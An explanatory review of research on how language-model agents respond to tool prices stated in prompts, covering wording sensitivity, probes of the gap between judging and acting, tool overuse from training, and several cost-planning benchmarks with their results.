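Rewording the description moved Phi-4 by 44 percentage points, from 50% to 94%. Under the original wording, it answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 98% when the harness printed the program's result in the prompt. If a developer had started with the second description, then switched to the original and added a price in the same edit, the 44-point fall would have looked like a strong response to the price.

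The instructions that came with the question also affected how often models called tools. Each question appeared in five wordings, and the one that ended "Respond with only the option letter" lowered call rates most. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and much larger model, called a tool in at most 3% of runs under that wording and in 61% to 100% under the other four. When the researchers removed the clause about the form of the answer, it called a tool every time. The clause doesn't mention tools, but a tool call in this setup is a line of text, so a model that takes the clause literally can't make one. This is the best evidence here that a phrase can act as an unintended instruction, and a sentence about cost is more likely to do so than one about letters.

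The clause's effect differed between models. On a set of questions about graphs, Llama-3.1-8B's call rate varied by 69 percentage points across the five wordings with the clause and by only 9 without it. For Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, removing the clause made little difference. There was almost no agreement across the six main models on which wordings produced the most calls. A control that shows no wording effect on one model therefore has to be repeated on the next. Large models can also be sensitive to wording. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called under almost every wording, but the 72-billion-parameter model from the previous generation had the widest variation of all.

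The position of the tool description also had large effects. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved it from just before the question into the system prompt without changing its words. For the wording most affected by the move, the call rate changed by 24 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. On the molecules, the move raised Qwen3-8B's call rate to 100% under every wording, but widened the range of Llama-3.1-8B's call rates across wordings from 22 points to 52. A tester who compares a price in the tool description with the same price in the system prompt should therefore also move a neutral sentence in the same way and compare the effects of the two moves.

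Some of this instability comes from calling tools in plain text. When three of the models used their own structured format for tool calls, all three called a tool on every molecule question under every wording. On the graph questions, the structured format reduced Llama-3.1-8B's range across wordings from 69 points to 1. On questions about financial tables, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B became steady, but Mistral-Small-24B's call rate varied more than with plain text, ranging from 28% to 90%. It makes sense to test a cost sentence in the format the agent will use.

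An agent's average call rate can stay nearly the same while many of its individual decisions change. On the graph questions, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate varied by only 6 points across wordings, but its decision whether to call changed with the wording on 38% of the items, because switches in one direction offset those in the other. The same could happen with a price if an agent dropped some worthwhile searches and added some worthless ones. Comparing decisions task by task, as well as the overall rates, would reveal these changes.

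Results also vary between identical runs. Repeating two sets of tool runs with the same prompts, and with the models always picking the most likely next token, changed 4% and 7% of the answers. Repeating one set of questions about tables changed 49%. A tester needs at least one such repeat to know how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Writing down in advance what each control should show is another safeguard. The two researchers did this, and several of their predictions failed. For example, they expected more room to write to make Qwen3-8B's calls much steadier, but it made almost no difference.

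### Whether judgement governs the call

None of the four routes explains what happens inside the model between reading a sentence and making a call. For the route through weighing to work, the agent must first judge whether the call is worth making and then act on that judgement. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the second step.

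The researchers first identified which problems each of four small open models needed help with. Each model tried every problem ten times without tools, and if it failed even once, they counted it as needing a tool for that problem. The set included 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers then offered each model a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the TruthfulQA questions, and recorded whether it used them.

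The models made unneeded tool calls or left out needed ones on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. Which error was more common varied by model and by task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unneeded calls on 38.2% of the problems and left out needed ones on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made unneeded calls on 15.0% and left out needed ones on 39.0%. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B left out needed calls more often (17.9%) than it made unneeded ones (13.2%). A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain this pattern.

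These percentages depend on a strict definition of need. A model that is right nine times in ten counts as needing the calculator, though the tool can raise its accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, which is worth $1 on a $10 task. If a call cost $2, the model would be right not to make it. When the researchers used five attempts instead of ten, the share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool fell from 32.0% to 26.2% on average, and with fifteen attempts it rose to 34.7%. The definition also ignores whether the tool would have helped. The mismatch therefore doesn't measure how often models decide badly under the rule, which depends on both the gain from a call and its cost.

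To find where the disagreement arises, Cheng and colleagues looked at the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while it reads the prompt. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model needed the tool, and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both probes worked moderately well or better on arithmetic, but the signal for need was weaker on TruthfulQA. The pattern that marked need and the pattern that marked a coming call were almost unrelated at the point in the network that produces the next token. In most of the disagreements, the probe for need was right and the model acted otherwise. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap, and found the same separation of the two patterns in a model with 70 billion parameters.

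The word "knowing" overstates the evidence. A probe shows that an outside classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it as a judgement. In arithmetic, the probe may respond to something as simple as the length of the sum, since harder problems look harder on the page. The researchers suggest that this is why arithmetic was easier. They tested the pattern for calling by pushing the hidden states along it, which reversed the wrong decisions in 66% to 100% of cases. They had no such test for need, and describe that result as a correlation.

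The information is at least good enough to act on. When the probe for need decided whether to force or block a call, Qwen3-8B's disagreement fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA questions. The lower figures are the probe's own error rates, because the model no longer made the decision.

A gap between an agent's judgement and its actions would complicate any test of a cost sentence. An agent could read a price of $3 correctly, judge that the search isn't worth it, and search anyway. Someone looking only at the call rate might then conclude that the agent had ignored the price. The sentence could also reduce calls by acting directly on the step that produces them, without changing the agent's judgement. One way to look for such a gap is to ask the model in a separate session whether a given call is worth its price, then compare its answers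 with the calls it makes when nobody asks.

### Overuse and habits from training

Overuse means calling a tool when the call doesn't help. To test their view that models underrate their own knowledge, Zeng and colleagues measured success without tools over 1,024 attempts per mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved without tools in more than 90% of attempts, and often made no calls on problems it almost never solved without them.

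Models underrating their own knowledge can't be the whole explanation. When the only tools on offer had nothing to do with the request, and so couldn't help however little the model knew, leading commercial models still called one in about 20% of cases, and open models in about 37%. In one condition of the molecule researchers' study, every tool returned "no information". On the questions about tables, four of the six models still kept calling tools until they reached the six-call limit in 17% to 68% of runs. By then the prompt contained several replies showing that the tool was no help, so the repeated calls look more like a habit than a mistaken estimate.

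Training can produce such a habit. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a reward that depended only on the final answer, and its calls on validation problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for right answers only. Right answers earned 1 before the deduction, and wrong answers earned −1. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time without a call, this deduction alone makes one call worthwhile only if the call raises that chance above about 82%. In a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 per problem and accuracy rose by about a point. The smaller model made its largest proportional cut on the problems where it needed the least help. Its calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per problem on school-level questions, and from 8.6 to 2.5 on one set of olympiad-level problems.

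This effect doesn't require a number. In another experiment, the same group trained models on pairs of correct solutions to the same problem and rewarded them for preferring the one with fewer calls. One 32-billion-parameter model then made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 3%.

A model with either kind of training may have learned a penalty on tool calls that appears in no description. The penalty is the same for a tool that costs a tenth of a cent as for one that costs $3, and it doesn't change when somebody corrects the text. If one agent calls a 50-cent search on 20% of tasks and another on 90%, the stated price may not be the reason for the difference. To find out, a tester has to measure how often each agent calls the search when the description doesn't mention the price. An agent that calls it on only 5% of tasks without a stated price can't call it much less often, so adding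 a price might appear to have no effect.

### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text doesn't show that a stated price changed the decision. A model might write that a search costs 50 cents, that it is already sure of the answer, and that it will therefore answer without searching. This shows that the model read the price, but it might have skipped the search even if no price had been listed, and written down some other reason.

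Cheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, from an experiment that used one-word answers instead of full reasoning. The models answered yes or no to whether a tool was necessary, then did the task. Their answers were a poor guide to real need, scoring between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models acted against their own answers on only 2% to 20% of the arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then made no calls. So a written judgement can steer the action that follows even when the judgement is wrong.

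Asking the question also changed the models' decisions about whether to call a tool on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, compared with runs in which they went straight to the task. Longer reasoning can have a larger effect. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 84% of the molecule questions with its reasoning mode off and on 12% with it on, although a limit on the length of its reasoning may explain part of the drop. A tester therefore can't switch reasoning on to find out why an agent that normally runs without it calls or skips a tool.

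The model's reasoning is more useful when the tester compares it across versions of the prompt. If the reasoning repeats each new price but the calls stay the same on tasks where they should change, the model is reading the price without acting on it. If the calls fall and the reasoning never mentions cost, the model may be responding to the sentence's form, treating it as an implied instruction, or weighing the cost without writing about it. An explanation written only after the call can't have caused it.

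A stricter test is to edit the model's reasoning. The harness stops the model just before it acts, replaces "50 cents" with "$5" in the reasoning, and lets it continue. If the model no longer makes the call, the price written in the reasoning influences the action. But that price no longer matches the one in the description, and the model may be reacting to the mismatch. The tester can reduce this problem by changing the description to match and comparing the result with a run in which only the description changes.

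## Measuring how agents respond to a stated price

To measure how a stated price affects an agent, a tester changes only the price in the tool's description, keeps the tasks, tool and model the same, and records how often the agent calls the tool and how well it does the tasks. Three papers from 2026 report similar experiments. In all three, the experimenters set a price that nobody pays, and none compares a true price with a false one. The experiments are therefore evidence about how agents respond to a stated price, but only indirect evidence about the harm a wrong price does.

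### The basic experiment

Suppose a tester has a search tool and 100 questions, each worth $10 if the agent answers it correctly. The tester first estimates how much searching helps on each question by running it several times with search forbidden and several times with search forced. The tester then lets the agent choose whether to search, changing the price stated in the tool description from 0 cents to 10 cents, 50 cents, $1, $2 and so on, and plots how often the agent searches and its score against the price.

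If the agent searches only when the gain exceeds the price, its call rate at each price equals the share of questions where the gain is larger than that price. With gains spread evenly between $0 and $4, for instance, the rate should fall in a straight line, from 100% when the search is free to 75% at $1 and 25% at $3. A flat line means the agent ignores the price. If the rate drops as soon as the description mentions a price and then stays level, the agent is probably treating any price as an instruction to search less.

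A plot of the score against the stated price should have two lines, one for the score before costs and one for the score after subtracting what the calls would cost at that price. As the price rises, the score before costs should fall slowly at first, because the agent should give up the searches with the smallest gains first.

The overall call rate may not show whether the agent dropped the right calls. Suppose a search gains $2 on 50 of 100 questions and nothing on the rest, and the call rate falls from 60% to 45% when the description states a price of 50 cents. The agent could have dropped 15 searches that gained nothing, or 15 that would each have gained $2.

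| | Calls where a search gains $2 | Calls where it gains nothing | Call rate | Total gain after paying 50 cents a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price stated | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | $50.00 |
| Price stated, agent drops useless calls | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | $57.50 |
| Price stated, agent drops useful calls | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 45% | $27.50 |

The price makes the user $7.50 better off in one case and $22.50 worse off in the other, so the tester should plot the call rate separately for questions that need the tool and questions that don't. The tester should also use separate runs to sort the questions and to test the price. Otherwise, a question that the agent once answered correctly by luck will look like one that doesn't need the tool.

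### How many runs it takes

A standard formula gives the number of independent runs *n* needed at each price to detect a change in call rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p* is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a fall from 60% to 45%, *n* is about 173. Detecting a fall to 30% takes only 42 runs at each price, but a fall to 50% takes 388 and a fall to 55% takes more than 1,500.

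The runs have to be independent, and repeated runs on one task are not. An agent that searches for the answer to a question once will usually search for it again, so the second run adds little information about how the agent treats other questions. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. If a tester runs 18 tasks ten times each, the 180 runs are equivalent to about 33 independent runs when ρ is 0.5, and to only 18 when the agent makes the same choice every time. Adding tasks therefore helps much more than repeating existing ones.

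Running the same tasks at every price reduces the number of tasks needed, because the tester can compare each task with itself. The number needed depends on how many decisions change. If the agent drops the call on 20% of tasks and adds one on 5% when the price changes, the call rate again falls by 15 points, and about 85 tasks are enough, each run once at each price.

### A search tool priced from nothing to $10,000

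Wu and colleagues tested six open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models had web search for three tasks and a calculator for three others. The search tasks were 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing that real users had mentioned to a chatbot, 500 questions from real chatbot users, and 314 short factual questions. The calculator tasks were 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 products of several numbers, and 1,000 squares of numbers with up to 40 digits.

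Each model did every task three times, once with the tool forbidden, once with its use required, and once with a free choice. The researchers counted a model as needing the tool if its answer without the tool was wrong or, on the open-ended tasks, if fewer than about 90% of the answer's factual claims were correct.

Some tool calls made answers worse, even when the calls were free. GPT-OSS-120B could describe 150 of the 500 topics well on its own, and searching moved 48 of these descriptions into a lower band of accuracy. Searching moved 154 of the other 350 into a higher band. For "Sky Blue", the model wrote an accurate paragraph about the colour without searching. With search results about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, it wrote about football instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct. Llama-3.2-3B got 17% of the multiplication problems right on its own and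 none with the calculator, yet it called the calculator every time.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the descriptions without searching and 0.86 when it always searched. Taking the better of the two results for each item would give 0.94, with searches on 39% of items. That figure overstates what good decisions about when to search could achieve, because it relies on choosing the better result after seeing both, and two runs of the same model differ partly by chance.

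For the price test, the harness expanded the search tool's description to include a price per call, a total budget of $10,000, the number of questions (500), how many the model had answered, and how many calls it had made. The price ranged from $0 to $10,000 a call. One version of the description also stated how many calls remained, while in the other the model had to calculate this. At $50 a call, for example, a model that had made 120 calls had $4,000 left, enough for 80 more.

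| Price per call | Calls the budget covers | Share of the 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | At least 500 | 100% |
| $50 | 200 | 40% |
| $100 | 100 | 20% |
| $2,000 | 5 | 1% |
| $10,000 | 1 | 0.2% |

At prices up to $20 a call, the budget covers a search on every question. The prompt assigns no value to a good answer or to leftover money, so it gives the model no reason to search less at $20 than at $1. A flat call rate in that range therefore doesn't show that the model ignores prices. Above $20, the price matters only because it limits how many searches the model can make, so the experiment tests how well models ration searches more than how they weigh a price against a gain.

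When the description stated the remaining calls, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent, and the harness did not stop them. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it even at prices above $50. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B responded only weakly to the price. The paper's account of these results mentions the six open models but not GPT-5.5.

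When the models had to work out the remaining calls themselves, all of them failed to control their spending. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer format printed in the paper puts the decision before the reasoning, so a model can't write out the arithmetic in its answer before deciding. The two models that kept closest to the budget in the easier version can both reason at length before they answer, which may have helped them, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

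Models that spent less did not necessarily use the budget well. To measure how well they used it, Wu and colleagues kept only the calls that the budget allowed, in the order the model made them, and added up their gains. Gemma and GPT-OSS did relatively well, while Llama and Mistral gained less despite making more calls. Most models gained slightly more from searching when the description gave no price. The researchers report a much larger difference for Llama and Mistral and suggest that the cost text distracted them. The Mistral result is hard to interpret because one table in the paper shows no searches on this task when there is no price, and another shows 172.

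### Whether the searches went to the right questions

The researchers also tested a setup in which the model did not decide when to search. They trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether the model needed help, then gave the available searches to the questions with the highest predicted need. This test limited the number of calls but did not state a price.

The table gives scores for the 500 descriptions with at most 200 searches. The random column is calculated from each model's scores with no searches and with a search every time, and is not in the paper.

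| Model | No searches | 200 searches at random | Model's own first 200 | 200 chosen by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 (about 150 searches) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 (no searches) | 0.75 |

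Gemma, Llama and the instruction-tuned Qwen did about as well as random choice. They searched on at least 92% of the questions when searches were unlimited, so their first 200 searches went to whichever questions came first. GPT-OSS did better, scoring 0.72 with about 150 searches, where random choice would have given about 0.66.

The classifier beat random choice by 3 to 5 points for every model except Mistral. It had an advantage over the models because it ranked all 500 questions before any searches were run, while an agent has to decide on each question as it arrives. A second classifier, trained to predict the gain instead of the need, did worse because the gain also depends on what the search returns. Predicted need can even be a bad guide to when to use a tool. On the word problems, the calculator lowered Mistral's scores, and giving it the calculator where it needed help cut its score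 from 0.51 to 0.43.

### A price on searches that find nothing

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a stated price when more searching was often pointless. Their agents answered questions that required two facts, using a small knowledge base and at most eight actions. The search tool failed for all or part of some runs, returning paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept searching.

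The system prompt stated the price, rather than the tool's description. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong or missing answer earned nothing, each search or lookup deducted 0.05 points, and the agent had to maximise its total. Since the value of a right answer and the price are both known, the decision rule applies directly, and another search is worth making only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

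After five useless results in a row, continuing rarely led to a correct answer. When the researchers replayed such runs with the three smallest models and made them answer at once, the models were right 15% to 17% of the time. When the models continued, they were right at most 7% of the time and made about 2.5 more calls, which would deduct another 0.13 points at the stated price.

The prompt with the price also told the agent that it had eight actions, that running out of them counted as a wrong answer, and that it could answer from memory. To isolate the price, the right comparison is with the same prompt without it. (The calls in the last column follow from the published scores before and after costs.)

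| Model | Score, no price | Score, price stated | Calls per question, no price | Calls per question, price stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.328 | 0.326 | 4.90 | 4.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 | 0.317 | 5.38 | 5.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.464 | 0.458 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.581 | 0.575 | 3.64 | 3.54 |

Stating a price in the prompt made almost no difference. On a failing source, the three smaller models typically waited until their last permitted action to answer either way. A simple stopping rule, such as answering after three to five results, would have earned them 0.07 to 0.17 points more per question after costs, though the researchers chose the best rule for each model after seeing the results.

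The limit on actions may have masked the effect of the price. When the researchers raised the limit from eight actions to sixteen, with no price stated, the same three models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and gained nothing by it. They seem to have treated the limit as a deadline to work up to. The experiment didn't test a price without a limit, the condition in which a price would be most likely to change what these models do.

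Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, appears to be the exception. On 200 questions, its score rose from about 0.52 with the plain prompt to 0.66 with the price, and its score after costs rose by 0.154 points. Nearly all of that gain, 0.145 points, came from more right answers. The remaining 0.009 came from fewer calls, with less than one saved for every five questions. If the price had caused the gain, we would expect a larger saving.

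The other statements in the prompt are a more likely cause. With the plain prompt and a source that failed throughout, Haiku almost always searched until it ran out of actions, without ever answering. On 284 such questions, it answered only one after five useless results, though it got 114 right when the harness made it answer at that point. Telling it that a missing answer counts as wrong could fix this without a price. Zhang and colleagues did not run Haiku with the limit and no price, so their results can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the price. In the open models, the limit produced the same improvement with or without the price.

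Some models copied the answer template and submitted the word "answer" in place of an answer, which counted as wrong. The researchers repaired this in most conditions by asking the model once more, but they report the runs with a price unrepaired, including Haiku's. Qwen3-8B submitted 364 such placeholders in 2,100 runs with the price, compared with 231 when the prompt stated only the limit, so its score of 0.458 is probably too low. The repair changes only answers and scores, so it does not affect the number of calls.

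### The same price in two kinds of task

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) puts the same statement about price into two versions of one task. The price here is for building a tool, which the agent can then reuse for free. The agent sees 60 items one at a time, drawn from eight types. Three types appear roughly 13 to 23 times each and the other five appear one to six times each, but the prompt does not identify the common types. The agent can buy a limited number of types. When it buys one, it earns a point for the current item and for every later item of that type.

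In the abstract version, the items are coloured balls and the agent writes "keep" or "pass". In the code version, they are numerical problems, and buying a type means writing a Python function that solves it. The agent earns its points whether or not the function works. Both prompts state a one-time price in points for each purchase. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 took the price test. The table shows its results when it could buy up to three types. "Bought at first sight" is the share of first appearances on which it bought the type.

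| Price per type | Balls: bought at first sight | Code: bought at first sight | Balls: points after costs | Code: points after costs | Best possible with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.7% | 97.3% | 37.5 | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 100% | 10.1 | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| 24 | 5.7% | 98.6% | −33.4 | −38.5 | 0.1 |

A price made Haiku wait in the ball task to see which colours kept coming up, but in the code task it bought almost every type as soon as the type appeared, whatever the price. Wang and Xu conclude that price affects the model's abstract choices but not its choices about code.

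Even with the balls, Haiku responded only partly to the price. At 24 points, hardly any type of ball is worth buying, yet when Haiku could buy only one colour, it bought one in every run. It collected 13.5 points on average, a net loss of 10.5. When colours were free, it had collected only 10.6 points, so the price did lead it to pick better colours. The price also changed when it bought them.

Buying early was sometimes reasonable, given what the prompt revealed. If every mix of types is equally likely, the first type to appear should turn up about 13 more times, according to the paper's calculation. An agent that buys it immediately for 10 points can expect a small profit. At 24 points, it should expect to lose about 10 points. The code version's 98.6% rate of early buying at that price is the clearest case in these three papers of an agent ignoring a price it should have acted on.

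The two versions differ in more than whether the agent has to write code. A ball's colour is obvious, but the agent has to work out the type of a numerical problem from its text. In a third version, Haiku saw the numerical problems but did not have to write code. With no price, it made 33% of its purchases at first sight in this version, compared with 28% in the ball version and 99% in the code version. This suggests that writing code caused the difference, but the price test did not include the third version.

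The experiment also shows how dependent runs limit what a tester can learn. The price test has 576 sessions, but they reuse the same 24 sequences of items, so Wang and Xu treat the sequences rather than the sessions as their sample. With a limit of three types, they find that raising the price from 0 to 24 points reduced buying at first sight by 20 percentage points more with the balls than with the code (95% interval 10 to 30).

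### When a price changes the right calls

The price seemed to have the most effect when the agent had little else to work out. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested searched less when the prompt stated how many searches remained, but none controlled its spending when it had to do the subtraction and division itself. Haiku became more careful when it only had to keep or pass a ball, but not when it had to write a function. In the experiment with the failing search tool, a price of 0.05 points had almost no effect compared with a fixed limit on actions. These comparisons mix different models, prices and prompts, so the pattern is a guess. A tester could check it by giving one agent the same price with and without the arithmetic done for it.

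Even when a price reduces calls, it can cut the useful ones. Gemma scored 0.80 on the descriptions when it searched on 92% of them, and 0.67 when the researchers kept only its first 200 searches. If a price made Gemma cut its searches to 40% without choosing them any better, accuracy would fall by about as much. A tester who saw only the call rate might record this as a sensible response. The same price would suit GPT-OSS better, because its choices of what to search for were already better than chance.

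These papers describe price results by model only for models released by October 2025. Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and date from 2024. The papers tested newer models too, but describe no price results for them, and some of these models behaved differently from the older ones. In the code version of the buying task, with no price, GPT-5.6 Sol made 39% of its purchases at first sight, compared with 99% for Haiku. When the search tool failed throughout, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 questions before running out of actions, with no prompting about limits or prices. The older results could overstate or understate how a model of late 2026 responds to a price, so someone writing tool descriptions for such a model would have to run the price test on it.

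## Testing plans that combine several priced tools

Many tasks take several calls, and an agent can often get the same result with different combinations of tools. It then has to compare the total costs of the plans, which is harder than deciding whether one search is worth 50 cents. The experiments below use invented prices and budgets, but none of them gives the agent a false price.

### Why the cheapest first step can lead to an expensive plan

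Suppose a user wants one figure from a company's annual report, and the agent has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Price |
|---|---|---|
| `find_report` | Finds the report's web address | 20 cents |
| `fetch_report` | Downloads the report from that address | 50 cents |
| `read_table` | Extracts the figure from the downloaded report | 30 cents |
| `get_figure` | Does all three steps in one call | 70 cents |

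An agent that always makes the cheapest useful call starts with `find_report`, continues with `fetch_report` and `read_table`, and pays $1.00 in total. The best plan is a single call to `get_figure` for 70 cents. Comparing prices per step also favors `find_report`, which costs 20 cents for one step, while `get_figure` costs about 23 cents for each of the three steps it covers.

The agent can recover part of the loss if it notices early. It should ignore the money already spent and compare only the remaining costs. After `find_report`, finishing step by step costs another 80 cents, so it should switch to `get_figure` and pay 90 cents in total. After `fetch_report`, it should continue, because finishing the original plan costs only another 30 cents.

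A budget can make the same mistake impossible to repair. With 75 cents, the agent can afford `get_figure` at the start. If it first pays 20 cents for `find_report`, the remaining 55 cents will not cover either `get_figure` or the other two steps together, so it can no longer get the figure.

Errors in stated prices also add up across a plan. The two plans differ by 30 cents, so an error in one price reverses the choice only if it is larger than that. But if the descriptions of the three small tools each understate their prices by 12 cents, the three-step plan appears to cost 64 cents. An agent that adds correctly will choose it and pay $1.00. A tester who corrected only one of the three prices would see the agent's choice change, even though no single error was large enough to cause the mistake on its own.

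### Finding the cheapest of many plans

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger version of this problem. The agent receives a travel request, such as a wish to visit a big city with a long history, and follows a fixed series of steps in which it records the traveller's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them one or more times and picks one. Each step has its own tool, and each run of consecutive steps also has a combined tool. The researchers removed the tool that does the whole task in one call, which leaves 15 plans without repeated work for a five-step task and 127 for an eight-step task.

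For each request, the harness draws a new price between 15 and 25 units for every single-step tool. A combined tool costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount that is as likely to be negative as positive. Plans with fewer calls are therefore no cheaper on average, so an agent can't score well just by minimizing calls. The price appears in the tool's description, for example as "This tool has a cost of 20.06 units."

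The researchers find the best plan with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route on a map. They treat each set of results the agent might hold as a place on the map, and each tool call as a road whose length is the call's price. In one illustration, an agent makes three calls priced at 22.22, 38.55 and 23.56 units, for a total of 84.33. The best plan starts with a combined tool for 40.73 and adds one for 42.67, for a total of 83.40.

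The prompt tells the agent that only the total cost counts and instructs it to list every possible plan, add up the prices and choose the cheapest. The table shows how often each model followed exactly the best plan, and how much more it paid on average than the best plan costs. The greedy rule is a program that always takes the tool with the lowest price per step.

| Model | Best plan, 5 steps | Best plan, 8 steps | Overpaid, 5 steps | Overpaid, leaving out tasks with redundant calls |
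|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.312 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.8% | – | 0.249 | 0.078 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.3% | – | 0.165 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.5% | 1.6% | 0.670 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.9% | – | 2.221 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3% | 5.3% | 0.477 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | – | 1.179 | 0.228 |
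| Greedy rule | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | – | 0.303 | 0.303 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that agents are substantially weak at planning around costs. The percentages support this, but the mistakes add very little to the cost. A five-step plan costs about 100 units, so even the greedy rule overpays by less than 0.3%, or $27 on a $10,000 bill. GPT-4o missed the best plan six times out of seven, yet apart from redundant calls it overpaid by about 0.2%. The benchmark mostly measures whether an agent can rank plans whose totals are nearly equal. Real tool prices may be much further apart, as they are in the annual-report example.

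Two further results suggest that comparing the totals is the hard part. When the researchers made the random amounts larger, so that plans differed more in price, the models chose the best plan more often. Models that wrote out a larger share of the possible plans before acting also did better, and that share fell as tasks grew longer. Listing more plans may not cause better choices, though, since a stronger model might do both.

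Some models overpay far more through redundant calls than through poor choices of plan. DeepSeek-V3.1's average overpayment falls from 2.22 units to 0.20 when tasks in which it repeated a call or kept going after it had finished are excluded. Nearly all of GPT-5's small overpayment also came from such tasks. In one run, Qwen3-14B obtained the final shopping recommendation on its third call and then made three more calls.

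### When prices change or tools fail midway

In other runs, Qian and colleagues changed the task after the agent had started. They tried four changes:

- The harness redraws all the prices without announcing it.
- The tool that the agent has just called fails, with an error message.
- The user announces new preferences.
- Some combined tools disappear from the list without notice.

The best plan is then the cheapest way to finish from the agent's current position, so money already spent doesn't count.

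Price changes lowered performance the most. The share of tasks on which GPT-5 followed the best plan fell by about 20 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5's share was 34.9%. A failed tool lowered the two models' shares by only about 5 to 10 points, although it altered the best plan more than new prices did. The researchers attribute this difference to the error message, which prompts the agent to plan again, whereas the agent has to notice a new price without such a signal. The prompt does instruct the agent to check for changes at every step.

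Some of the fall would happen even if the agent noticed every price change, because it now has to choose correctly twice. If Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the best plan 84% of the time and the second choice is as hard as the first, it should get both right about 70% of the time, but it did so only roughly 45% of the time. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 91%, compared with roughly 75% observed. It is therefore plausible that the agents missed some price changes, though the calculation is rough. The researchers did not compare total spending in these runs, so we don't know how much money a missed price change wastes.

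### An order to minimise cost

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested a similar skill on more varied tasks. They took planning tasks that five models had all solved, added alternative tools, and gave each tool a cost. The goal was a correct plan with the lowest total cost. The models wrote complete plans without running any tools, and another language model judged whether each plan would work.

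| Model | Correct plans | Average cost on tasks that all five solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 12.94 |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 13.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 13.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5% | 16.15 |

On the tasks that all five models solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans cost 25% more than Gemini 3 Pro's, a far larger difference than any in CostBench. Sun and colleagues see "preliminary economic rationality" in the stronger models, but this is hard to judge because they don't list the cost of the best possible plan beside these averages. The differences in correctness are small. The paper reports 106 tasks, but a score of 91.2% isn't possible with 106 tasks. All five percentages fit 57 tasks, and if that was the number, the best and worst models are five tasks apart.

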